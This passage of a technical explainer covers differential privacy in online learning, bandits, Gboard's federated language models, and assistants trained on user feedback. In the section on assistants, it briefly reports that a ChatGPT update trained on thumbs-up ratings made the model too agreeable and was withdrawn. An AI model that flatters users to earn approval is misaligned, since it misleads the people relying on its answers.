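The proof by Li, Wang and Ye needs a small δ. Sanyal (2026), in *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes*, proved in October 2026 that for the three markets, at ε = 1/100 and any δ up to 1/4, every private learner must make at least order

min{(log T)^(2/3), 1/δ}

mistakes. The next table shows the growth rates for the three markets when ε is constant.

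| δ | Unavoidable mistakes | Best known learner |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1/T | log T | log T |
| about 1/log T | (log T)^(2/3) | log T |
| (log T)^(−2/3) or more | 1/δ | 1/δ |

The learner in the bottom row publishes each patient's full record with probability δ and applies Littlestone's algorithm to the published records. This learner satisfies the definition of privacy with ε = 0, but with a million patients and δ = 0.2 it would publish about 200,000 records.

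Sanyal's adversary doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. It tosses a coin to choose North or South as the source, then works in L stages, where L is about log₃ T. In each stage it picks a random third of the remaining rounds and continues there. If it picks the middle third, then with probability p it also places a North shopper somewhere in the first third. A larger p creates more chances for mistakes but also reveals more about the coin toss. Sanyal proves that the information revealed is at most of order p² + Lp³ + Lpδ. If δ is small enough, the adversary can therefore set p to about L^(−1/3), which gives order L^(2/3) mistakes.

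The result matters more for theory than for practice. With the constants in the proof, the bound exceeds one mistake only when T has hundreds of digits. Even without the constants, for a million patients it improves on the earlier bound only when δ is above about 0.003, which is far too large to be safe. For small enough δ, how the number of mistakes grows with T is already settled.

The dependence on d is less clear. Noah Golowich and Roi Livni found the first general learner with order log T mistakes in 2021, but its bound is doubly exponential in d. Lyu reduced the bound to about d^9.5·(log T)·log(1/δ)/ε. For d = 3, d^9.5 is about 34,000, while the corresponding factor in the lower bound is only 3. These results assume an oblivious adversary. Li and colleagues' paper on adaptive adversaries also achieves order log T against patients who react to the published rules, but again with a doubly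 exponential factor. Li, Wang and Ye prove that purely private learners fail against such patients when there are infinitely many markets, just as these learners failed with many experts in the previous section.

### Answering only the current patient

The halving attack works because the clinic publishes its prediction for North shoppers in every round, even when the patient comes from East. If the clinic instead tells each patient only that patient's own prediction, even a million East shoppers learn nothing about its prediction for North shoppers. The clinic can then aim for joint privacy, which limits what everyone else's predictions reveal about a patient's record but not what the patient's own prediction reveals.

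Cohen and colleagues designed a predictor for this setting that works for any number of markets. It predicts "healthy" until about log(1/δ)/ε patients have tested positive, then uses a private count to find the market they share. After a delay, it starts to predict "infected" for shoppers from that market, with a probability that rises in small steps, one for each such shopper, from δ to 1 − δ and then to 1. Shoppers from other markets are still told "healthy", so they can't tell how far the change has gone. One patient's record shifts the sequence of probabilities by one step, which affects only the limited number of shoppers who arrive during the change. The predictor makes on the order of (log(1/δ))²/ε² mistakes, however large T is.

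Sanyal extended this to every class with finite d. The predictor builds a list of candidate rules, at least one of which is very likely to be good, and moves from one to the next. On patients for whom the old and new rules agree, nobody can see the switch. On the others, it delays the switch, and each delay is nine times as long as the previous one. The expected number of mistakes is at most

2^(2^(c(d+1)²)) · (log(2/(εδ)))²/ε²

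for some constant c. The list can be exponentially long in d², and multiplying the delay by nine for each candidate makes the bound doubly exponential. If c were 1, the leading factor would be 65,536 for d = 1 and about 10¹⁵⁴ for d = 2. A 2023 predictor by Haim Kaplan and colleagues has a bound that grows as d²·(log T)², which is far smaller for any realistic T.

These bounds prove that prediction is easier than publishing rules, but only for a large δ. At δ of about 1/log T, publishing requires order (log T)^(2/3) mistakes, and prediction needs only order (log log T)². At a safe δ of about 1/T, log(1/δ) is log T, so the prediction bound grows as (log T)². At ε = 1 and a million patients, ignoring constants, the bound is about 190 mistakes, compared with 14 for publishing the rule. Prediction never has to be worse, because the clinic could run the publishing method internally and release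 only the answers. But for the three markets, the known bounds show no advantage for prediction at a safe δ.

### Publishing a model or serving answers

Some classes cannot be learned privately from a fixed sample, and they provide a stronger argument for releasing only predictions. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) studies a system that starts with a training set and then answers an unlimited number of questions. If the system uses only that training set, its task is as hard as publishing a rule, because a private learner could then learn a rule from the same number of examples. The system therefore has to keep learning from the questions people ask, and it must protect those questions as well as the training data.

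According to Lyu, this approach needs a sample size that grows only with the square of the VC dimension, the largest number of patients for whom the class allows every combination of results. For temperature cut-offs this dimension is 1, although the Littlestone dimension is infinite. So a clinic could privately tell patients whether their temperature suggests an infection, even though it couldn't privately publish the cut-off. However, the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the patients are distributed.

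*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) points out that an owner who trains a model privately can publish it, and anyone can then use it any number of times without further privacy loss, by the post-processing property. If the owner instead trains the model without privacy and protects only its answers, the guarantee covers a fixed number of answers.

If the owner does publish, the cost depends partly on how often the rule is updated. Lyu notes that a search or recommendation service may want to update its model every second, even though informative events are rare. Over a year, T is about 31.5 million with updates every second and 365 with daily updates, so log T is nearly three times as large with updates every second. Daily updates reduce the part of the cost that depends on log T, but an outdated rule can stay in use for up to a day.

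## Learning systems in use on personal data

Most of the bounds so far assume that each person contributes only once. Attias and colleagues, for example, treat each round as a different user. This assumption fits a trial of a one-off operation, but a keyboard, a shop or a health app collects data from the same people every day, and a small ε for one day's data guarantees little privacy for a year's data.

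### People who come back

Event-level privacy protects one contribution, so neighbouring data streams differ in a single round. User-level privacy protects everything one person contributes, so neighbouring streams can differ in every round that person took part in.

Suppose a woman reports her symptoms to an app 1,000 times, and the app protects each report with ε = 0.01. If each report falls into a separate batch, her privacy loss is 10 by basic composition or about 1.8 by advanced composition, as in the earlier example. If they all enter the same noisy total, her loss is 10 by group privacy, and advanced composition can't reduce it because there is only one release. The event-level guarantee hides whether she had a headache on a particular day, but it may not hide that she has migraines.

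The obvious remedy is more noise. Chowdhury and Zhou adapt private LinUCB, which chooses treatments from noisy running totals, to people who return up to M₀ times. One person can now change each sum in the binary tree M₀ times as much, so the noise needs M₀ times the standard deviation. The regret is of order

d·√T + d^(3/4)·√(M₀T/ε),

where T counts visits and d is the number of features. The next table gives both terms for d = 5, a million visits and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

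| Visits per person, at most | Regret from learning | Regret from privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 10,600 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 33,400 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 106,000 |

With 100 visits per person, which is T^(1/3) here, the bound grows at the T^(2/3) rate mentioned earlier. Their shuffle-model algorithm matches that rate if each person appears at most once in each of 100 batches. With these numbers, though, its bound is about twice as high (83,000 against 38,000) because it updates only between batches.

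Another approach relies on frequent visitors, who each provide enough data to learn from alone. *Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies clients, such as phones, that each make their own choices and share what they learn through a server. Its algorithm, ROBIN, combines the clients' own estimates of the reward weights. These estimates don't grow with the number of visits, so the noise doesn't have to grow either, as it would if the clients sent running totals.

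User-level protection then doesn't change how fast regret grows once ε is above roughly 1/√M, or 0.01 for 10,000 clients, apart from a factor of d·log T in the upper bound. ROBIN's analysis assumes that near-ties for the best arm are rare and that each client's best choices vary enough across contexts to reveal every weight. If the clients don't trust the server, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at least 1/ε times as high under the same assumptions, up to a limit of M times, where the clients do no better than if they learned separately.

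### Keyboards

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the best-documented private learning system in use. It uses small language models to suggest and correct words. In federated learning, a phone computes a change to the model from its owner's typing and sends only that change to a server. Google protects the combined changes with DP-FTRL, which adds correlated noise to running totals of gradients.

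*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that the first Gboard production model with a formal privacy guarantee predicted the next word in Spanish. Google launched it in February 2022. In July 2025, Xu and Zhang announced in *Synthetic and federated* (2025) that all Gboard production language models trained on user data had such guarantees.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models. It measures their protection by zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which limits privacy loss with a single number, ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is half the square of the η used earlier for Thompson sampling, so it also limits how often an observer can guess correctly. The next table covers four of the models that re-rank candidate words as people type. The ε values are for δ = 10⁻¹⁰,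 and the success rates are for an observer who starts with even odds that a particular device took part.

| Language | Devices (millions) | ρ | ε | Highest success rate | Fewer modified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.6 | 0.32 | 5.13 | 66% | 0.7% |
| French | 2.8 | 0.61 | 7.31 | 71% | 1.8% |
| German | 3.2 | 0.89 | 9.01 | 75% | 1.0% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 | 0.99 | 9.56 | 76% | 1.7% |

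Under pure differential privacy, an ε of 9 would allow an observer to become almost certain whether a person's data was used. These guarantees are stronger than their ε suggests, because with Gaussian noise a privacy loss that large almost never happens. Their ε is high because δ is set very small, so ε has to be large enough to cover all but the rarest losses.

The guarantee protects each device, so it is weaker for a person who types on both a phone and a tablet. Xu and colleagues also do not count the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning, and they assume that the devices follow the protocol.

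The models remained useful because each training round included at least 6,500 devices. In tests on several languages, 500 devices with a noise level of 0.54 gave about the same final accuracy as 6,500 devices with a noise level of 7. The noise per device is the same in both cases, but the 13 times higher noise level makes ρ 168 times smaller for a device that takes part equally often. Larger rounds make devices return sooner, which cancels some of this privacy gain. In live tests, the private next-word model for American English was about as accurate as the non-private model it replaced. In five European languages, the private models were 8% to 12% more accurate than the older, simpler models.

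Google put a timer on each phone to limit how often it took part in training. The privacy parameter ρ depends on how many rounds a device can join and how far apart those rounds are, and the timer controlled both only roughly. For the Spanish next-word model, a longer timer helped lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.35. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) later extended a simpler way of generating correlated noise to training in which devices take part several times, and tested it on four production tasks.

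### Collecting first and training later

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) described the system Google now uses to train Gboard models. Phones upload encrypted typing data instead of model changes. Only approved programs running inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's processor, can decrypt the data. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to read its data, so outsiders can inspect how those programs add noise.

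Because all the data arrive before training starts, the program can evenly space the rounds in which each device takes part. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and trained for 5,000 rounds of 6,500 devices, or 32.5 million places in total. No device needs to take part more than three times, with about 1,800 rounds in between. Under the old system, a device could take part eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. To reach the same ρ of 0.232, the old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise.

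Google then compared a model from the new system with its production model in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.1 and 7.5. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified were unchanged, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

A server crash could weaken the guarantee. If a restarted program repeated a finished round, it would publish the same data with fresh noise, and anyone could average the two versions to reduce the noise. The system therefore lets a restarted program continue only from the last published result or later.

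The largest models that Daly and colleagues have trained this way have 10 million parameters, far fewer than the model behind a chatbot.

### Word counts, product experiments and bandits

Operators also use differential privacy to collect statistics. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary by randomising each user's words on the device and combining the reports anonymously. The published list for American English has ε = 0.315 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a far stronger guarantee than the language models have, but the task is much easier because it only requires finding words that many people type.

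Product experiments are closer to the bandit problem, but the privacy results for them come mostly from simulations and theory. Ponte and Ferecatu, who simulated the business school's website, also show that privacy doesn't change the growth rate of regret if each visitor's privacy setting is adjusted to the amount of data on that visitor's segment. Protection weakens under this schedule as a segment's data accumulate, because the learner then explores less.

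No company is widely known to run a live bandit or recommender system with a published ε. The keyboard models show that private learning from running totals works at scale, but no comparable evidence exists for systems that choose what each person sees and learn from the response.

### Assistants that learn from their users

AI assistants increasingly work this way. The prompt is the context, the response is the arm, and a rating or other sign of approval is the reward. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that an update to ChatGPT had included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had withdrawn the update because the model had become too agreeable. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, wrote in September 2025 that it trains its code-suggestion model on whether users accept the suggestions and releases new versions several times a day. Neither company described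 a differential privacy guarantee for this training.

*On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (He and Zhou, 2025) studies how much more data policy optimization would need to guarantee differential privacy. Changing one prompt changes the model and therefore every later response, so the paper treats the dataset as a set of users with one prompt each, much as Table DP uses one row per patient. At each step, the algorithm takes a fresh batch of users, computes the average gradient, adds Gaussian noise to it and updates the model.

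The number of users it needs to bring the gradient's length down to α is of order

1/α⁴ + √d/(α³ε),

where d is the number of parameters. He and Zhou describe the privacy term as lower-order because it grows more slowly as α shrinks. That is correct if d stays fixed, but d is large in practice. With α = 0.1, ε = 1 and 10 million parameters, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 3.2 million, ignoring constants. The privacy term becomes the smaller one only when α is below about 0.0003. Training only a small part of the model would reduce d and with it the cost. The guarantee also covers only one prompt per user, so someone who talks to an assistant every day would need the user-level methods above.

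A different approach protects the people whose ratings trained a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. In best-of-N sampling, an assistant writes several responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Someone can try to find out whether a certain rating was in the training data by sending many related prompts and looking for small shifts in which responses the assistant returns.

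Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to each score before the assistant picks the highest. This is the exponential mechanism again, so the choice is ε-private. The noise has a second benefit. A reward model makes mistakes, and an assistant that always picks the top score tends to pick responses that the model overrates. Some noise is therefore useful anyway, and privacy adds no regret, up to constant factors, once ε is above

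ε* = 2Δ·√C / e.

Here Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score, e is the reward model's typical error, and C measures how far the ideal responses are from those the assistant usually writes. With Δ = 0.1, C = 2 and e = 0.35, the threshold is about 0.8. A less accurate reward model lowers the threshold because its scores should be trusted less to begin with.

However, that ε applies to one response. Over 1,000 responses, the privacy losses can add up to 800. To keep the total at 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, each response could use an ε of only about 0.006, and the noise would have a scale of about 34. With rewards from 0 to 5, the paper's example of a typical range, the assistant would choose almost at random. The operator also can't check the threshold in advance, because C is unknown. The paper's second algorithm doesn't need to know C, and its privacy loss depends on how soon it accepts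 a response, not on the number of candidates. But its regret grows with the noise at every ε. Training the reward model under differential privacy would avoid the build-up, since the operator could then use the model any number of times without further privacy loss.

Xu and Zhang write that Google trains small Gboard models privately and uses them to identify the synthetic examples that most resemble real typing. It then gives those examples more weight when it adapts the large model that proofreads text. The large model never trains on users' own text, and the small models' privacy guarantee covers everything the large model learns from them.

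### Who bears the cost

The same amount of noise matters more in a small group. Suppose a trial learns separately for each group of patients which of two drugs is better. The drugs cure 80% and 60% of patients, and ε is 0.1. The leading term of the central-model bound then gives the following figures.

| Patients in the group | On the worse drug, no protection | On the worse drug, ε = 0.1 | Cures lost per 1,000 patients, ε = 0.1 |
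|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 | 360 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 480 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 600 | 1.2 |

The number of patients given the worse drug hardly depends on group size, so the smallest group loses 60 times as many cures per person as the largest. If the doctor wants the same results in every group, the smallest group has to accept a larger ε.

Gboard's small language groups have received weaker protection. Google used the same noise level for all its next-word models, but devices in a small population have to take part more often. With 6,500 devices in each round, Portugal's population of about 830,000 runs out after 128 rounds, so a device there could take part in 8 of the model's 530 rounds. One of the two models for American English had about 15 million devices, and each could take part in 2 of 1,360 rounds. The Portuguese model had a ρ of 1.86 and the American one had a ρ of 0.25.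 An observer guessing whether a device's data was used could be right up to 83% of the time for the Portuguese model and 64% for the American one.

Devices also have unequal chances to contribute. Under the old Gboard system, phones could train only when they were charging, on Wi-Fi and free for long enough. For a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices (24%) contributed in 38 days. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Devices that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. The new system collected data from 17.8 million devices in six days and used all of them equally.

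Sarkar and colleagues address another kind of fairness, between people who arrive at different times. Average regret allows a learner to treat a few early patients very badly if later patients do well. Nash regret replaces the average of the patients' expected rewards with their geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone's expected reward is close to zero:

Nash regret = μ* − (E[μ₁] · E[μ₂] · … · E[μ_T])^(1/T),

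where E[μ_t] is the expected mean reward of the treatment that patient t receives.

Suppose one drug cures 80% of patients and another cures 1%. If a doctor gives the bad drug to the first 100 of 1,000 patients and the good one to the rest, the average regret is 0.079 and the Nash regret is 0.284. If the doctor instead tosses a coin for each of the first 200 patients and gives the rest the good drug, the expected number of cures is the same, but the Nash regret is 0.102, because no patient was certain to get the bad drug.

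Their algorithm, DP-NCB, starts with random assignment and then switches to a UCB-style rule with noisy averages. In the central model, its Nash regret is of order

√(K·log T / T) + K·(log T)²/(εT),

so privacy adds little in a long trial. In simulations it had much lower Nash regret than private algorithms designed for average regret. The constants are large, however. With the published stopping rule, a million patients and ε = 1, random assignment ends only after one drug has about 504,000 cures. With two drugs that cure 80% and 60%, that would take about 1.26 million patients, so the doctor would toss coins for the whole trial.

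A low Nash regret doesn't guarantee that a treatment works for every group of patients. A learner that gives everyone the drug with the highest average cure rate has a Nash regret of zero, even if that drug fails for one ethnic group.

### Encryption, access limits and deletion

Companies often protect personal data in other ways, by computing on encrypted data, restricting access or deleting records. These methods protect stored data but don't limit what the learner's choices reveal. Even if a perfectly secure computer ran the repeat-or-switch rule, the published list of assignments would reveal almost every patient's outcome.

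*Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits* describes a system that lets several companies, such as an airline and a hotel site, train one recommender without showing each other their data. The system splits every number into random shares that add up to it. To hide the number 1, for example, one company might hold 583 and the other −582. Each company can add shares on its own, but multiplying or comparing the hidden numbers requires the companies to exchange messages, which adds overhead.

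With two companies and ten arms, the system was nearly 500 times slower than an ordinary bandit, even with both companies simulated on one machine. Finding the highest score among 100 arms was 34,000 times slower, and the running time grew with the square of the number of companies. The guarantee assumes that the companies follow the protocol and don't collude. Whoever displays the recommendation must know which arm the system chose, and only the learner's random exploration hides the data behind that choice.

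Even a system that adds noise can leak data through its timing. Abhimanyu Dubey and Alex Pentland published a private bandit algorithm for groups of hospitals in 2020. Each hospital added noise to its data before sharing, and all the hospitals shared whenever new data at any one of them passed a test. Zhou and Chowdhury (2023), in *On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits*, point out that the test used the raw data. Suppose two hospitals have each treated one patient, and the test triggers sharing. The second hospital knows that its own patient didn't trigger it, so it learns something about the characteristics of the first hospital's patient.

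Zhou and Chowdhury stop the leak by having the hospitals share on a fixed schedule. They also find that the original analysis counted the noise from only one hospital. With M hospitals, the regret is of order M^(3/4)·√(T/ε), which is M^(1/4) times the original claim, or twice as high for 16 hospitals. Adding a shuffler between the hospitals and the server restores the original rate.

Trusted hardware improves access control but doesn't replace noise. Google's new system hides raw data from the company's engineers, but the models it releases would reveal typing data if the training program added no noise. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current hardware has known security weaknesses. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round.

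Deleting a patient's data can reveal what it contained. Suppose drug A has cured 26 of 37 patients (70.3%), drug B has cured 28 of 40 (70%), and the doctor always prescribes the drug with the higher cure rate. Alice, who took A, asks the hospital to delete her data. If A cured her, its tally becomes 25 of 36 (69.4%), and the next patient gets B. If not, it becomes 26 of 36 (72.2%), and the next patient still gets A. A nurse who knows the original tallies can tell from the next prescription whether A cured Alice. Deletion also can't undo prescriptions that already depended on her outcome.

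### What the rules ask for

Data-protection law doesn't set a value for ε. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, exempts anonymous information, from which nobody could identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, stated in December 2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and named differential privacy as one technique that regulators can take into account. A company can therefore use a small ε as evidence of anonymity, but it can't assume that any particular value is enough.

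NIST published the final version of its voluntary guidelines for evaluating differential privacy in March 2025. NIST advises evaluators to check the unit of protection as well as ε, because the same ε can protect one event or a whole person, and to consider security, access control and bias against small groups. By this standard, a company that advertises an ε without stating whether it covers a day or a lifetime of data omits information needed to evaluate the claim.

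Regulators of clinical trials already worry that adaptations reveal interim results, but their concern is the conduct of the trial rather than patients' privacy. Investigators who knew which drug was ahead might enrol different patients or treat them differently. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore recommended in its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs that only people independent of the trial's conduct should see comparative interim results. ICH E20, an international draft guideline released for consultation in 2025, also covers the confidentiality of interim results.

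A trial sponsor can make such inferences harder by keeping the exact adaptation rule from the investigators. The guarantee of differential privacy holds even if everyone knows the rule. Secrecy may be enough while a trial is running, but sponsors often publish the protocol afterwards. Anyone who also obtains the list of assignments can then work out patients' outcomes, as in the eight-patient trial.
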